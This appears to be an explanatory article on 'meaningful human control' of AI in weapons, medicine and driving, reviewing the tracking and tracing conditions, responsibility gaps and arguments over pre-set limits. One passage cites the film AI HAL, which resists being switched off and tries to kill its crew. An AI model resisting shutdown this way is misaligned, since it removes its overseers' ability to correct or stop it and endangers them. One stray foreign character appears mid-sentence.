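# Meaningful human control of AI in health, sex and war, and whether there can be too much of it

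## What meaningful human control is and where the term came from

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough control over artificial intelligence (AI) systems and other automated machines to prevent their errors, and that at least one person can fairly be held responsible for what they do. Campaigners coined the term in 2013 for the debate on weapons that find and attack targets without a person's approval. It has since spread to medicine, self-driving cars and AI in general (Nathan Wood, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, 2026).

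One example explains most of what "meaningful" means in this term. An operator sits in front of a computer and presses "fire" when it indicates a target. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at the United Nations (UN), described such a person as acting "without cognitive clarity or awareness" and denied that this is human control in any substantive sense. In an earlier version of the example, from Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the person presses the button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

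His presence isn't enough, because a wire from the computer to the trigger would fire the same shots at the same targets. He is free not to press, so he formally has a veto, but with only the light to go on, he is no more likely to stop a wrongful strike than a lawful one. If the target turns out to be a school bus, it seems unfair to blame him for a mistake he had no means of seeing, even though his was the only human hand involved. Better information would help only if he also had time to use it, so a well-briefed operator with two seconds per target is not much better off.

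### A phrase for a quarrel about British policy

Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, coined the term "meaningful human control" in a paper the group published on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

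The paper, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), criticised an ambiguity in government policy. A month earlier, a defence minister, Lord Astor, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, however autonomous the weapon is, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing.

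"Meaningful" was the missing qualification, and the group attached it to each individual attack. It named three minimum requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners need to know the target area, the reason why a system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
- Action: a human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
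- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

A person who only presses the button meets only the requirement that a human act. Article 36 allowed that one attack might include several target objects, but it said control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require a person to consider the target, the context and the likely effects in good time.

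Three years later Roff and Moyes reduced the idea to two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The other is that some forms of control, such as merely pressing a button, are not enough. Hardly anyone disputes the first. As Article 36 remarked, no state was likely to defend a weapon that roams at will, killing people without reporting back. The idea's substance therefore depends on the second premise, which rules out inadequate control without defining adequate control. Roff and Moyes partly filled this gap by asking for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability to a certain standard. They left it to political choice how much of each is sufficient.

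The phrase caught on quickly. At the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, most of the states that spoke stressed the importance of meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions, according to Human Rights Watch (2014). Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons why the phrase was welcomed. Requiring control would still allow some autonomy in weapons, unlike the pre-emptive ban that campaigners were also calling for. People understand the word "control" without technical training, so diplomats, lawyers and engineers could talk to one another. Delegates could also discuss how much control people ought to have instead of trying to define "automation" and "autonomy", an old and apparently hopeless task.

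States had good reasons to like the phrase, but their liking it is weaker evidence that they agreed on anything, as observers noticed early. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), called the concept an approach to the discussion and not a solution to the questions that autonomous weapons pose. In *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff reports that Moyes privately described it as a "political concept", meant to get states to the negotiating table.

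The term's openness also led to disagreement about what it means. Arthur Holland Michel (2026) writes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that to people who want a total ban, the phrase implies a hand directly on the trigger, while to others, an engineer who codes part of the targeting software years earlier exercises some of the control. He concludes that the term is too vague to regulate with. Roff thinks that much of the confusion comes from misreading. In her account, the phrase referred to the rules and processes by which people govern a weapon's use. It never referred to physical control over the weapon, which nobody has over an arrow or a shell either once it is in the air.

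The 2013 text mostly supports her, since it requires a human act to start an attack, not one for every shot. But "a positive action by a human operator" is easy to read more strictly, and Wood argues that some versions of the requirement are disguised bans because they implicitly forbid ever running a weapon in a fully autonomous mode. UN delegates have since switched to the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which he regards as the latest version of the same idea. The talks continue, and in November 2026 states gave an expert group two more years to develop an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

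### Loops, weapons and recommendations

Military writers describe a person's place in an automated process using the term "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision. With a human on the loop, the system needs no human input, but a person watches and can override it at any point. With humans off the loop, nobody can guide or stop the system once it is running.

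The German SMArt 155, a sensor-fused munition, is an existing example of an off-the-loop weapon. Gunners fire it over an area that a commander has marked out shortly before. Its sensors search that area for a set pattern, for example the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. The commander cannot control what it hits after the launch. Article 36 pointed out that the engine of a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match.

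Such a munition is an autonomous weapon system: a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does, not on how it looks or how sophisticated it is. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that some autonomous weapons use no AI, while a remotely operated drone is not autonomous if its operator makes the decisions about targets and force. A weapon with a supervisor on the loop still counts as autonomous if it will attack unless the supervisor stops it.

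A decision-support system, by contrast, recommends a decision, but a person formally makes it. The best-known military examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has used to identify alleged targets in Gaza. A Romanian news report, Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), warns against confusing such tools with autonomous weapons. It also reports human rights groups' concern that operators may come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically, without real control over the decision.

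The man who presses a button to fire when a computer cues him is, strictly speaking, using a decision-support system, because the computer makes a suggestion and he makes the final decision. He is in the loop. So the example that gave the debate on autonomous weapons its central term doesn't require an autonomous weapon, which helps explain why the term spread so easily. A doctor who signs off whatever diagnosis the software proposes is in much the same position. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports broad agreement that simply approving what an AI system suggests is not enough, especially when lives are at stake.

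The loop terms therefore describe where a person stands, with little indication of how well that person controls anything. Wood observes that someone in or on the loop may not understand the machine, its limits or the situation well enough. Roff goes further and considers "the loop" an unhelpful construct altogether. Writers disagree about whether a person off the loop can have meaningful control through limits set beforehand.

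### Responsibility before and after the fact

Lawyers care about control because responsibility depends on it. Abbink and colleagues distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the duty of whoever controls something to take care that it does no harm, from backward-looking responsibility, which means answering for harm that has already happened. Meaningful human control should serve both by keeping people in a position to catch a system's mistakes and by ensuring that someone can fairly answer for a wrongful act.

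The man at the button lacks both control and accountability, but a person can be held accountable without having control. A hospital could ask a junior doctor to sign a form accepting liability for every output of a diagnostic program that she has no power to correct. A complaint could then name her, but the program would make just as many errors. Abbink and colleagues argue that the law can't declare a person to be in control merely because it would be convenient to have someone to blame. The person must first be in control by some independent test, and only then can they be held accountable.

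Where no one passes the test, there may be a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Abbink and colleagues describe three features of AI systems that make this more likely. First, the systems can work too fast for a person to step in responsibly. Second, many of them, especially deep neural networks, are hard even for their designers to understand. Third, many developers, companies, users and regulators shape how a system behaves, often with different interests, so each may have contributed to the harm without contributing enough to be held responsible for it.

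One of their examples is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian when its automated system did not brake in time and the human operator did not intervene. The courts found only the operator liable, but the US transport safety board named the company's inadequate safety culture as a key cause, and Abbink and colleagues think the Arizona regulator arguably bears some responsibility too. Somebody did answer for the death, so this isn't a clear case of a responsibility gap, but one person seems to have answered for the failings of several parties. The definition of meaningful human control needs the word "fairly" because a rule that only required someone to be held responsible would have been satisfied in Tempe.

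### The handbook of 2024 and the question of too much

By the 2020s philosophers, lawyers and engineers were working on the idea, and the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, edited by Mecacci, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), collects their work in sixteen chapters. It has an introduction and four parts, on philosophy and ethics, law and governance, design and engineering, and interdisciplinary and systemic perspectives. Across these disciplines, the book covers four fields of application: automated mobility, recommender and decision-support systems, AI and robots in cure and care, and AI in the military.

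The six editors say they aim neither to unify the debate nor to defend any particular notion of meaningful human control. Two of them, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, had proposed an influential definition in 2018, with one condition on the reasons to which a system responds ("tracking") and another on the people who can answer for it ("tracing"). Not choosing a definition is probably wise after a decade of argument about the word "meaningful", but readers have to check what each chapter's author means by control.

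They also warn, unusually for a book devoted to control, that control "should not be overrated". Loosening it need not lead to malfunctions or responsibility gaps, they argue, and it can make people safer where the machine is faster and more accurate than a human. They note, for example, that a self-driving car does not drink. Their argument is about a trade-off, in which human control is worth having but sometimes makes people less safe overall.

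Chapter 14 is "Too much control? Health, sex and war", by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. According to the editors, he asks whether there could be too much control, and explores how high levels of "technological control" might affect people for the worse. The editors' phrase can mean control over technology or control by means of it. A surgeon who can halt a robot has control over technology, while a clinic that monitors whether patients take their pills uses technology to control the patients.

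The title also includes sex, which is not one of the handbook's four fields. Considering sex alongside medicine and war calls into question assumptions that the weapons debate could leave unexamined, about who has control, what they control and whom that control should benefit. In war, the者 candidates for control are commanders, operators and programmers, all on the same side, but in a hospital they include the doctor and the patient, who may want different things. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were using the phrase without saying whether they meant control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. Medicine and sex add treatments, devices, partners and one's own body to that list. A commander's control over a weapon mainly protects the people it might hit by mistake, while a patient's control over her own treatment protects the patient herself. In sex, control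 over one's own body is a protection, but control over somebody else's may be the harm that person needs protection from.

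## The two conditions: tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

A man who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on intends to press the button, causes the shot and could refrain. If he still lacks meaningful control, a definition has to explain what he is missing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, drawing on the philosophical debate about free will and when people control their actions well enough to deserve blame for them. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person must be able to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

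### Why they started from free will

Everything people do has causes, such as their genes, their upbringing and their situation. Incompatibilists think nobody can be responsible for an action that such causes fully explain. Some of them, called libertarians, believe people have a special power to escape these causes and are responsible because of it. Free will sceptics deny that anyone has this power and conclude that nobody is ever responsible.

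Neither view helps much with machines. If responsibility depends on a power that only people have, it seems to vanish as soon as someone hands a decision to a machine, no matter how good the machine is or how careful the person is. And if nobody is ever responsible for anything, there is none for a designer to preserve.

Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Hobbes and Hume required, roughly, only that an action come from the person's own desires and intentions, without coercion. The man at the button passes that test, which is a good reason to think it is too weak. Present-day compatibilists also require a capacity to act on reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on one of these theories, without taking a side on whether it is the right theory of responsibility in general. A convinced libertarian can therefore reject their account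 at the outset, but anyone who thinks a commander can be responsible for what a missile does after launch already accepts its basic idea.

The theory they chose comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who published it in 1998. In their view, a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires, first, that the mental process behind the action be "moderately reason-responsive". Given strong reasons to do something else, the process would lead her to recognise them and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in trouble in the street may know that he ought to go out and help, yet stay indoors. His phobia makes him unresponsive to a reason he accepts, so it would be harsh to blame him.

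The process must also be the person's own. A brainwashed person might respond perfectly well to reasons, but those reasons would be somebody else's. A person makes the process her own by believing, on proper evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly blame or praise her for them. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew how it worked when she chose to rely on it.

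Fischer and Ravizza examine the process that actually led to an action, and consider other scenarios only to see what that process is disposed to do. They do not require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. This approach suits machines that run without supervision, but it causes problems when a person's job is to intervene.

### From one mind to a machine with many makers

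Guidance control was a theory about processes inside one person's head. To apply it beyond the individual, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who think the mind extends beyond the brain, into the body and the tools a person uses. If a tool can be part of how someone decides and acts, so can a weapon or a car, and the two tests then apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines. The argument probably doesn't need such a bold theory of the mind, because it only requires that people can act through machines, as they do through letters and traps.

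Reason-responsiveness then becomes tracking, a term taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee just before the end. When she comes back, she sees Federer win and switches off. She doesn't know that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. Play later resumes, and he wins this year's final too. Her belief that he is the champion is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed it even if he had lost. Nozick concludes that she doesn't know it, because knowledge has to track the facts.

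Machines can also be right by accident. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new ones correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. So a good record doesn't show that a system tracks the relevant reasons. That depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, and how reliable it has to be depends on its purpose.

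A system under meaningful control must respond to people's reasons as well as the facts. Its output should change if there are children at a target, and change again if the people there turn out to be fighters with explosives and this alters what the commander has reason to do. Under the official definition, people must be able to show and check that the system responds to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effect.

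The ownership condition becomes a tracing condition. Philosophers already used "tracing" to explain why a drunk driver who can hardly control the car at the moment of the crash is still responsible: he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. With autonomous systems, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before he depends on the system, he ought to check, or have someone check, whether it will let him do his duty. If he skips the check and the system then locks him into a bad manoeuvre, he is responsible because of that omission. If he did all he reasonably could, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors he relied on. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible for users.

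In the final definition, what the system does must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person

- understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and its possible effects in the world, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

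### A pump that can fail in two ways

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient morphine overnight and adjusts the dose by itself. The staff want to relieve his pain without slowing his breathing dangerously. The pump measures his breathing and cuts the dose when it slows, and he can press a key when he is in pain. The nurse in charge has learned where the sensor tends to fail and knows she will have to answer for how the ward uses the pump. Both conditions hold, even while she is in another room.

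Suppose the breathing sensor is replaced with one that measures only movement. The new sensor did well in trials because the patients whose breathing slowed also lay still, but a restless patient could go on receiving morphine while his breathing fails. The nurse learned about this weakness in training, yet on a busy evening she connects a restless patient anyway. Tracking fails because the dose no longer changes with the patient's breathing, which is what gives her a reason to change it. Tracing still holds because she was in a position to understand the danger and her own role, so people can fairly hold her responsible.

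In the next case, the pump has its good sensor back, but the people are different. The engineers know how the pump can fail but assume that watching for failures is the ward's job. The nurses accept that job, but their training never mentioned any failures, so they don't know what to look for. The dose still follows the patient's breathing and pain. But tracing fails, possibly years before anyone is harmed, because nobody both understands the failures and feels responsible for watching for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who feel responsible for it but overrate it. They say this arguably creates a responsibility gap.

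Both conditions can also hold while people do something terrible. In their account, a commander who uses a weapon because she knows it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers has meaningful control over it. The weapon responds to her reasons, which are bad ones, and she is clearly to blame. They accept this result, since they never meant control to guarantee good behaviour. But it doesn't fit well with their claim that current autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition partly because the weapons can't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires. That claim treats the law's reasons as the relevant ones, rather than the commander's own.

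### Whose reasons, and in what order

The definition requires only that the reasons be human, not that they be the operator's. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws even when its passenger is in a hurry. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat whose reasons matter in each setting, and how closely a system must follow them, as moral and political questions. They expect a care robot to be more responsive to a user's distress than a shop robot. Two people could therefore agree about everything a car does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

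In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) tried to make the condition usable for cars that switch between a human driver and an autopilot by arranging reasons on a "proximity scale". As Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, distal reasons concern why a system adopts a strategy, and proximal reasons concern how it applies one. Society's values and norms are distal, while a driver's reasons for handling the car in a certain way are proximal. With this approach, a designer has to work out who has a stake in the car's behaviour, place their reasons on the scale and write a rule for conflicts.

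*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) quotes a simple rule of this kind from their work: the car should act on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Lucy, on her way home in her automated car, would like to take the wheel, so the car lets her. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction ahead, and she isn't slowing down. Her wish to drive now conflicts with safety, a more distal reason, so the car takes back control.

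Calvert and his colleagues have since added the vehicle and its surroundings to the scale and used it for parts of the tracing condition too. They also developed a model that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert over the car. Such a score could help compare two designs, but it can't show that the designers ranked the right reasons.

The ranking matters more outside traffic. On a public road, it makes sense for society's rules to override the wishes of whoever is in the car, because other people could die. But if a hospital programmed a device to always put hospital policy above the patient's wishes, the device might satisfy the rule perfectly and still give the patient less say over her own body than she should have.

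Designers can also narrow the range of reasons a system has to handle. Engineers already specify a self-driving car's "operational design domain", the conditions in which it is designed to work. In 2022, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed adding explicit moral boundaries to create a "moral operational design domain". In Kozlovski's illustration, these boundaries might forbid a car to drive over lawns except in an emergency, and forbid it to assess the passenger's choice of destination. The car would not drive over a neighbour's flower bed, but it would take a gambling addict to the casino, even if he planned to gamble away his child's college fund.

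Changing the surroundings is another way to achieve tracking. A car that can't cope safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control on a road where it never meets one, because nothing on its route requires a response it can't give. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore count separate lanes as one such change.

### When the reasons don't settle the question

Kozlovski argues that even if everyone agrees whose reasons count, a system may have no definite answer to track, because reasons often fail to show either that one option is better than another or that the two are equally good. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". The standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but nobody would think them so equal that one might as well toss a coin. This problem is different from disagreement,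 since it can arise for one person who has all the information.

A commander whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages could negotiate or punish, and he has to weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to have software give each consideration a number and compute the best response, because the numbers would impose a precision that the reasons lack. Moral boundaries or a ranking do not remove the difficulty of weighing the reasons. It would remain even if systems tracked only good reasons, as Veluwenkamp (2022) proposes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*.

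The objection seems partly mistaken when applied to the proximity scale. Kozlovski reads the scale as giving every reason a numerical value in a common unit of importance. But the rule in Lucy's case needs only an order of precedence. Safety outranks her wish to drive because it is more distal, and nobody has to calculate by how much. The objection does apply when the competing reasons are equally distal, as when two patients need one organ and there are good reasons for giving it to either.

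Defenders of tracking can reply more broadly that the condition requires a system to respond to reasons but doesn't require that there always be one right response. A program that rules out the unacceptable options and presents the rest to a person has responded to all the reasons there are. Some theorists whom Kozlovski cites would have systems make no recommendation when no single response is right. Kozlovski worries that this might make the systems nearly useless if such cases are common, but a short list of acceptable options is still useful.

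The objection is more damaging to tracing. If a program recommends giving the organ to patient A, a doctor who follows the advice should be able to explain why. "Because A is younger" is a reason in A's favour, but it leaves out everything that favoured B and doesn't show that A's claim was stronger. Perhaps no such explanation exists, because the designers resolved the tie in the code and the doctor never learned about it. She would at least need to know that the program made a trade-off, and how.

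In one solution, which Kozlovski takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, a person commits to one of the options and so gives herself a reason to prefer it. This works best when the choice is about that person's own life. Kozlovski mentions a choice between an operation that would prolong someone's life but leave them in severe pain, and a shorter life without the pain. If the medical facts don't settle which is better, it isn't clear why the doctor's commitment should, let alone the designer's. The tracing condition, as stated, requires only some human who understands and takes responsibility, so the patient, the doctor or the designer could satisfy it.

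### The thermostat

The best-known worry about the tracking condition is that it requires too much of machines. Wood illustrates it with his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold, so Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature. The thermostat doesn't respond to that reason, or to any other. Yet it does what he set it to do, and it would be odd to say that it was out of his control.

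Wood also considers a more sophisticated thermostat, in case a simple one doesn't count as autonomous. It uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to him. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, which is bad for his colleague. Wood thinks the device remains under his meaningful control even if he can change the setting only early in the morning, and that he has simply forgotten his obligations.

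His other example is a man who fires a gun blindly into the air. The man can't determine where each bullet will land, but he controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. Wood argues that if this weren't meaningful control, a gust of wind would be enough to take control away from any marksman. He also objects that the law of war has never required weapons to track reasons, because under that law weapons aren't expected to make decisions. He thinks limits set before launch can give people enough control over a weapon they can't call back.

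A defender could start by pointing out that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators and the interfaces as part of the system, so it is the thermostat and its owner together that must respond to reasons. If the owner had remembered his colleague's illness, he would have turned up the heating, and the room would have been warmer. Moderate reason-responsiveness requires no more than that. People who forget things can still act on reasons, which is why others can blame them for forgetting.

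This reply works for the thermostat, but it makes the tracking condition too easy to meet. If the system includes enough people, almost anything tracks reasons, because somebody could nearly always have acted differently beforehand. The condition could then no longer support the complaint that autonomous weapons are too inflexible for a battlefield. To avoid this, a defender has to say how quickly and reliably the people must be able to pass a new reason on to the machine. Once a morning is enough for an office thermostat, but probably not for a weapon in a town where civilians are moving about.

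A different reply draws on Veluwenkamp's proposal, which, according to Kozlovski, separates normative reasons, which are good reasons for doing something, from motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on. The thermostat follows its owner's motivating reason, since he wanted 72°F, but misses the normative reason that his colleague might fall ill. If tracking concerns motivating reasons, the thermostat passes, but so does the weapon of the commander who wants to kill civilians. If it concerns normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp wants, both fail, and the problem in Wood's example remains. A defender can reply that relevance depends on a device's purpose and setting. An office thermostat doesn't have to respond to a visitor's illness, but one in a ward for premature babies should respond to theirs. This is a fair reading, since the definition includes the word "relevant", but whether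 a device passes then depends mostly on someone's judgment of what is relevant.

The gun is a harder case for Wood than he allows. Everyone agrees that the man who fires it is to blame for whatever he hits. But once he has pulled the trigger, where the bullets land doesn't depend on who is standing there, and no one can stop them from killing a child. This shows that someone can be to blame for harm he doesn't control, even where tracking fails. It doesn't show that tracking is unnecessary, because people want control over weapons mainly so that nobody gets shot by mistake. Wood's fear that bad weather would abolish control also seems exaggerated, since a marksman can allow for a light wind.

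So Wood refutes the idea that a device must itself respond to every moral reason its owner has, which some of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's writing about weapons suggests. But Wood doesn't refute the weaker claim that people and machines together must respond to the important reasons in time.

### Answering for what one couldn't stop

After the Uber crash in Tempe, which killed Elaine Herzberg, only the safety driver was liable in court, despite Uber's poor safety culture. Kozlovski lists the others who might have shared the responsibility: the designers, the software engineers, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads, and Uber itself. Merely picking one of them, or the safety driver, after the event would not satisfy the tracing condition. The person responsible needs suitable physical and mental training, and the technology must let them act on their responsibility.

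Those requirements are sensible, but the official definition of tracing covers only understanding. A test driver who knows that the software sometimes fails to recognise pedestrians, and that everyone will blame her if it hits one, satisfies both parts of it, even if nobody can watch an empty road for hours and still brake in the second or two that remain. Outside the definition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do write that tracing calls for people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" against bad outcomes, and they want designers to study whether drivers can in practice do what the design expects of them.

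The omission may stem from the idea of guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza were asking about someone who acts herself, and in that case it may not matter whether she could have brought about a different outcome. But a safety driver is there to change the outcome when the machine goes wrong. If she can't, understanding the danger makes her position worse, because she can see the crash coming and will be blamed for it. Tracing therefore needs a third requirement, that the person has the time, means and authority to change the outcome, during the operation or before it.

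Without such a requirement, an organisation could appoint someone to absorb the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the organisation and its technology. A company could even describe this arrangement as human control, since a trained person is at the wheel and has accepted responsibility in writing.

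A person can also have every power to act and lack the knowledge to use it. Kozlovski retells a story about Herbert, who has the final say over hiring at his company. A program advises him to reject an applicant called April, and he does. The program is biased against Black women, but it is an accredited product and gives no explanations, so he has good grounds to trust it. Kozlovski distinguishes three questions about his responsibility:

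- Accountability: does he deserve blame? Apparently not, since he had no way of knowing that he was discriminating.
- Answerability: can he justify the decision? He can explain why he followed the program, but not why it rejected April.
- Attributability: does the decision express his own values? Nothing in the story suggests that it does.

Herbert may deserve more blame than this suggests, since he could have read April's application himself and, having the final say, arguably owed her that. Still, it would be strange to hold him wholly responsible when the developers and the accrediting body were better placed to find the bias. As with the pilot, responsibility should go back to the people who made it impossible for him to check. Explanations from the program would help, but an explanation wouldn't have given the driver in Tempe more time to brake, and Kozlovski cites a later book in which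 Santoni de Sio calls explainability neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

How to help a safety driver depends on why she can't intervene. If the warnings come too late, engineers may be able to make them earlier. If her attention drifts, shorter shifts or a second person in the car might be enough. But if no realistic design gives her time to react, responsibility should be traced to whoever at the company decided to put the car on the road with her as its safeguard.

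## Whether control must be exercised in the moment

A safety driver who can't brake in time has little power over her car. The manager who chose its route, top speed and hours on the road has much more, but he used that power before the car set off and may be asleep when it hits someone. If people must exercise control in the moment, nobody controls this car, and nobody could have meaningful control over any machine that runs unsupervised. But the manager may be in control, even while asleep, if people can exercise control beforehand.

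People often delegate a task to software, AI or robots because they want it done more reliably, and then fear that machines are taking control away. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) gives this puzzle its name, since new technology is often meant to improve our control over a task. Di Nucci sees something similar in politics, where citizens hand decisions to representatives and experts so that the country is well run, and then feel powerless.

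### Controlling something and having control of it

Six years earlier, in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) criticised the "ideal of direct control", roughly the belief that people are safe only with what they consciously steer themselves. They argue that this ideal doesn't fit even ordinary human action. A beginner at tennis has to look at the racket to hit the ball, but a good player doesn't. Adults walk along a pavement without thinking about their steps. These people can pay less attention because they have become good at the task and so have more control over it.

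This is not a contradiction if control is a capacity, as Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue, rather than an activity. On their view, the activity of controlling (watching, checking, adjusting) is neither necessary nor sufficient for having control. The walker has control without doing any controlling. A security guard who watches a bank's door all night while thieves get in from underneath is controlling without having control. The same is true of the man who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on.

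Their example of delegating to a machine is the automatic lighting in an office corridor. Nobody flips a switch any more, but the staff arguably have more control over their energy use than before, because people are often too lazy or forgetful to turn lights off. This depends on the staff keeping control of the arrangement as a whole. If the department chose the lights at a meeting and could reverse that decision at another, it controls them, even without an off switch. The staff don't control the lights if the university's administrators imposed them and the staff have no say, even if they like the result.

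Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think delegation is sometimes unwise. They prefer direct, conscious control when a routine may conflict with a person's wider goals, or when somebody else may take over the routine and turn it against that person. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark thinks about every step, although he has been walking since he was a toddler. They also admit that an organisation may automate something because of market pressure rather than because the machine does it better.

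They are stricter about weapons than about lights. They think a political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones may be responsible for what the drones do, but doubt that she still controls them if there is no shut-down button. This fits their view of control as a capacity, since the office staff could still change the lights they never touch, while the leader used her power when she approved the drones and no longer has it. Their opening example, the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, suggests the same difference. HAL does much of the crew's work from the start, and becomes terrifying when it resists their plan to switch it off and tries to kill them.

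The distinction between control and controlling is a good defence of machines that people could stop but rarely do, though not yet of machines that nobody can stop.

### Wood's argument for limits set beforehand

Wood takes that further step. He argues that even an off-the-loop weapon can be under meaningful human control, roughly as follows:

1. A machine makes no decisions. It executes a process that people have set up.
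2. The people who deploy it can limit beforehand what it will do, and these limits express what they want done.
3. If they understand the machine well enough to foresee what it will do within the limits, its operation there extends their will.
4. Meaningful control over a machine requires no more than this. In particular, it doesn't require control over every outcome, which nobody has with any weapon.

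The first premise is controversial, but not much depends on it. Whether or not a machine "decides" to fire at a bulldozer, one can still ask if the people who launched it foresaw this and tried to prevent it.

Wood supports the second premise with a long list of possible limits. Some are physical. A weapon with one grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Users choose other limits for each mission. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. They could also require all its sensors to agree before it fires, or upload a list of markings that identify objects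 it must never strike. Using Sean Welsh's terms, Wood places these users in the "policy loop", where humans set the rules, and not in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

The third premise makes competence a condition of control. When it holds, Wood calls the machine a "will-extending" system. For example, a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. He wanted to hit each armoured vehicle that the weapon hits. Someone who launched the same weapon without knowing how it works could not claim this.

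With a "will-offloading" system, people hand over the judgment itself. Wood's main example is decision-support software that recommends targets to an analyst. If she trusts it more than herself and approves whatever it proposes, she is in the loop and formally makes every decision but has no meaningful control. Someone planning to use an autonomous weapon has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before the weapon does anything, while the analyst starts thinking only after she has seen the software's recommendation, which is likely to influence her judgment.

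Wood accepts that well-designed software and good training can make an analyst a better judge, so not all decision support is will-offloading. A commander can also offload his will before launching an autonomous weapon, if he copies its area, hour and target type from a planning program without thinking about them. Wood's two terms therefore describe ways of using machines better than kinds of machine.

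He supports the fourth premise with comparisons. Soldiers lay anti-tank mines, launch fire-and-forget missiles and fire long-range artillery, and few people think these weapons are out of control just because nobody can call them back. Similarly, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting, knowing that there may be civilians inside, has control of the grenade even if it kills one of them.

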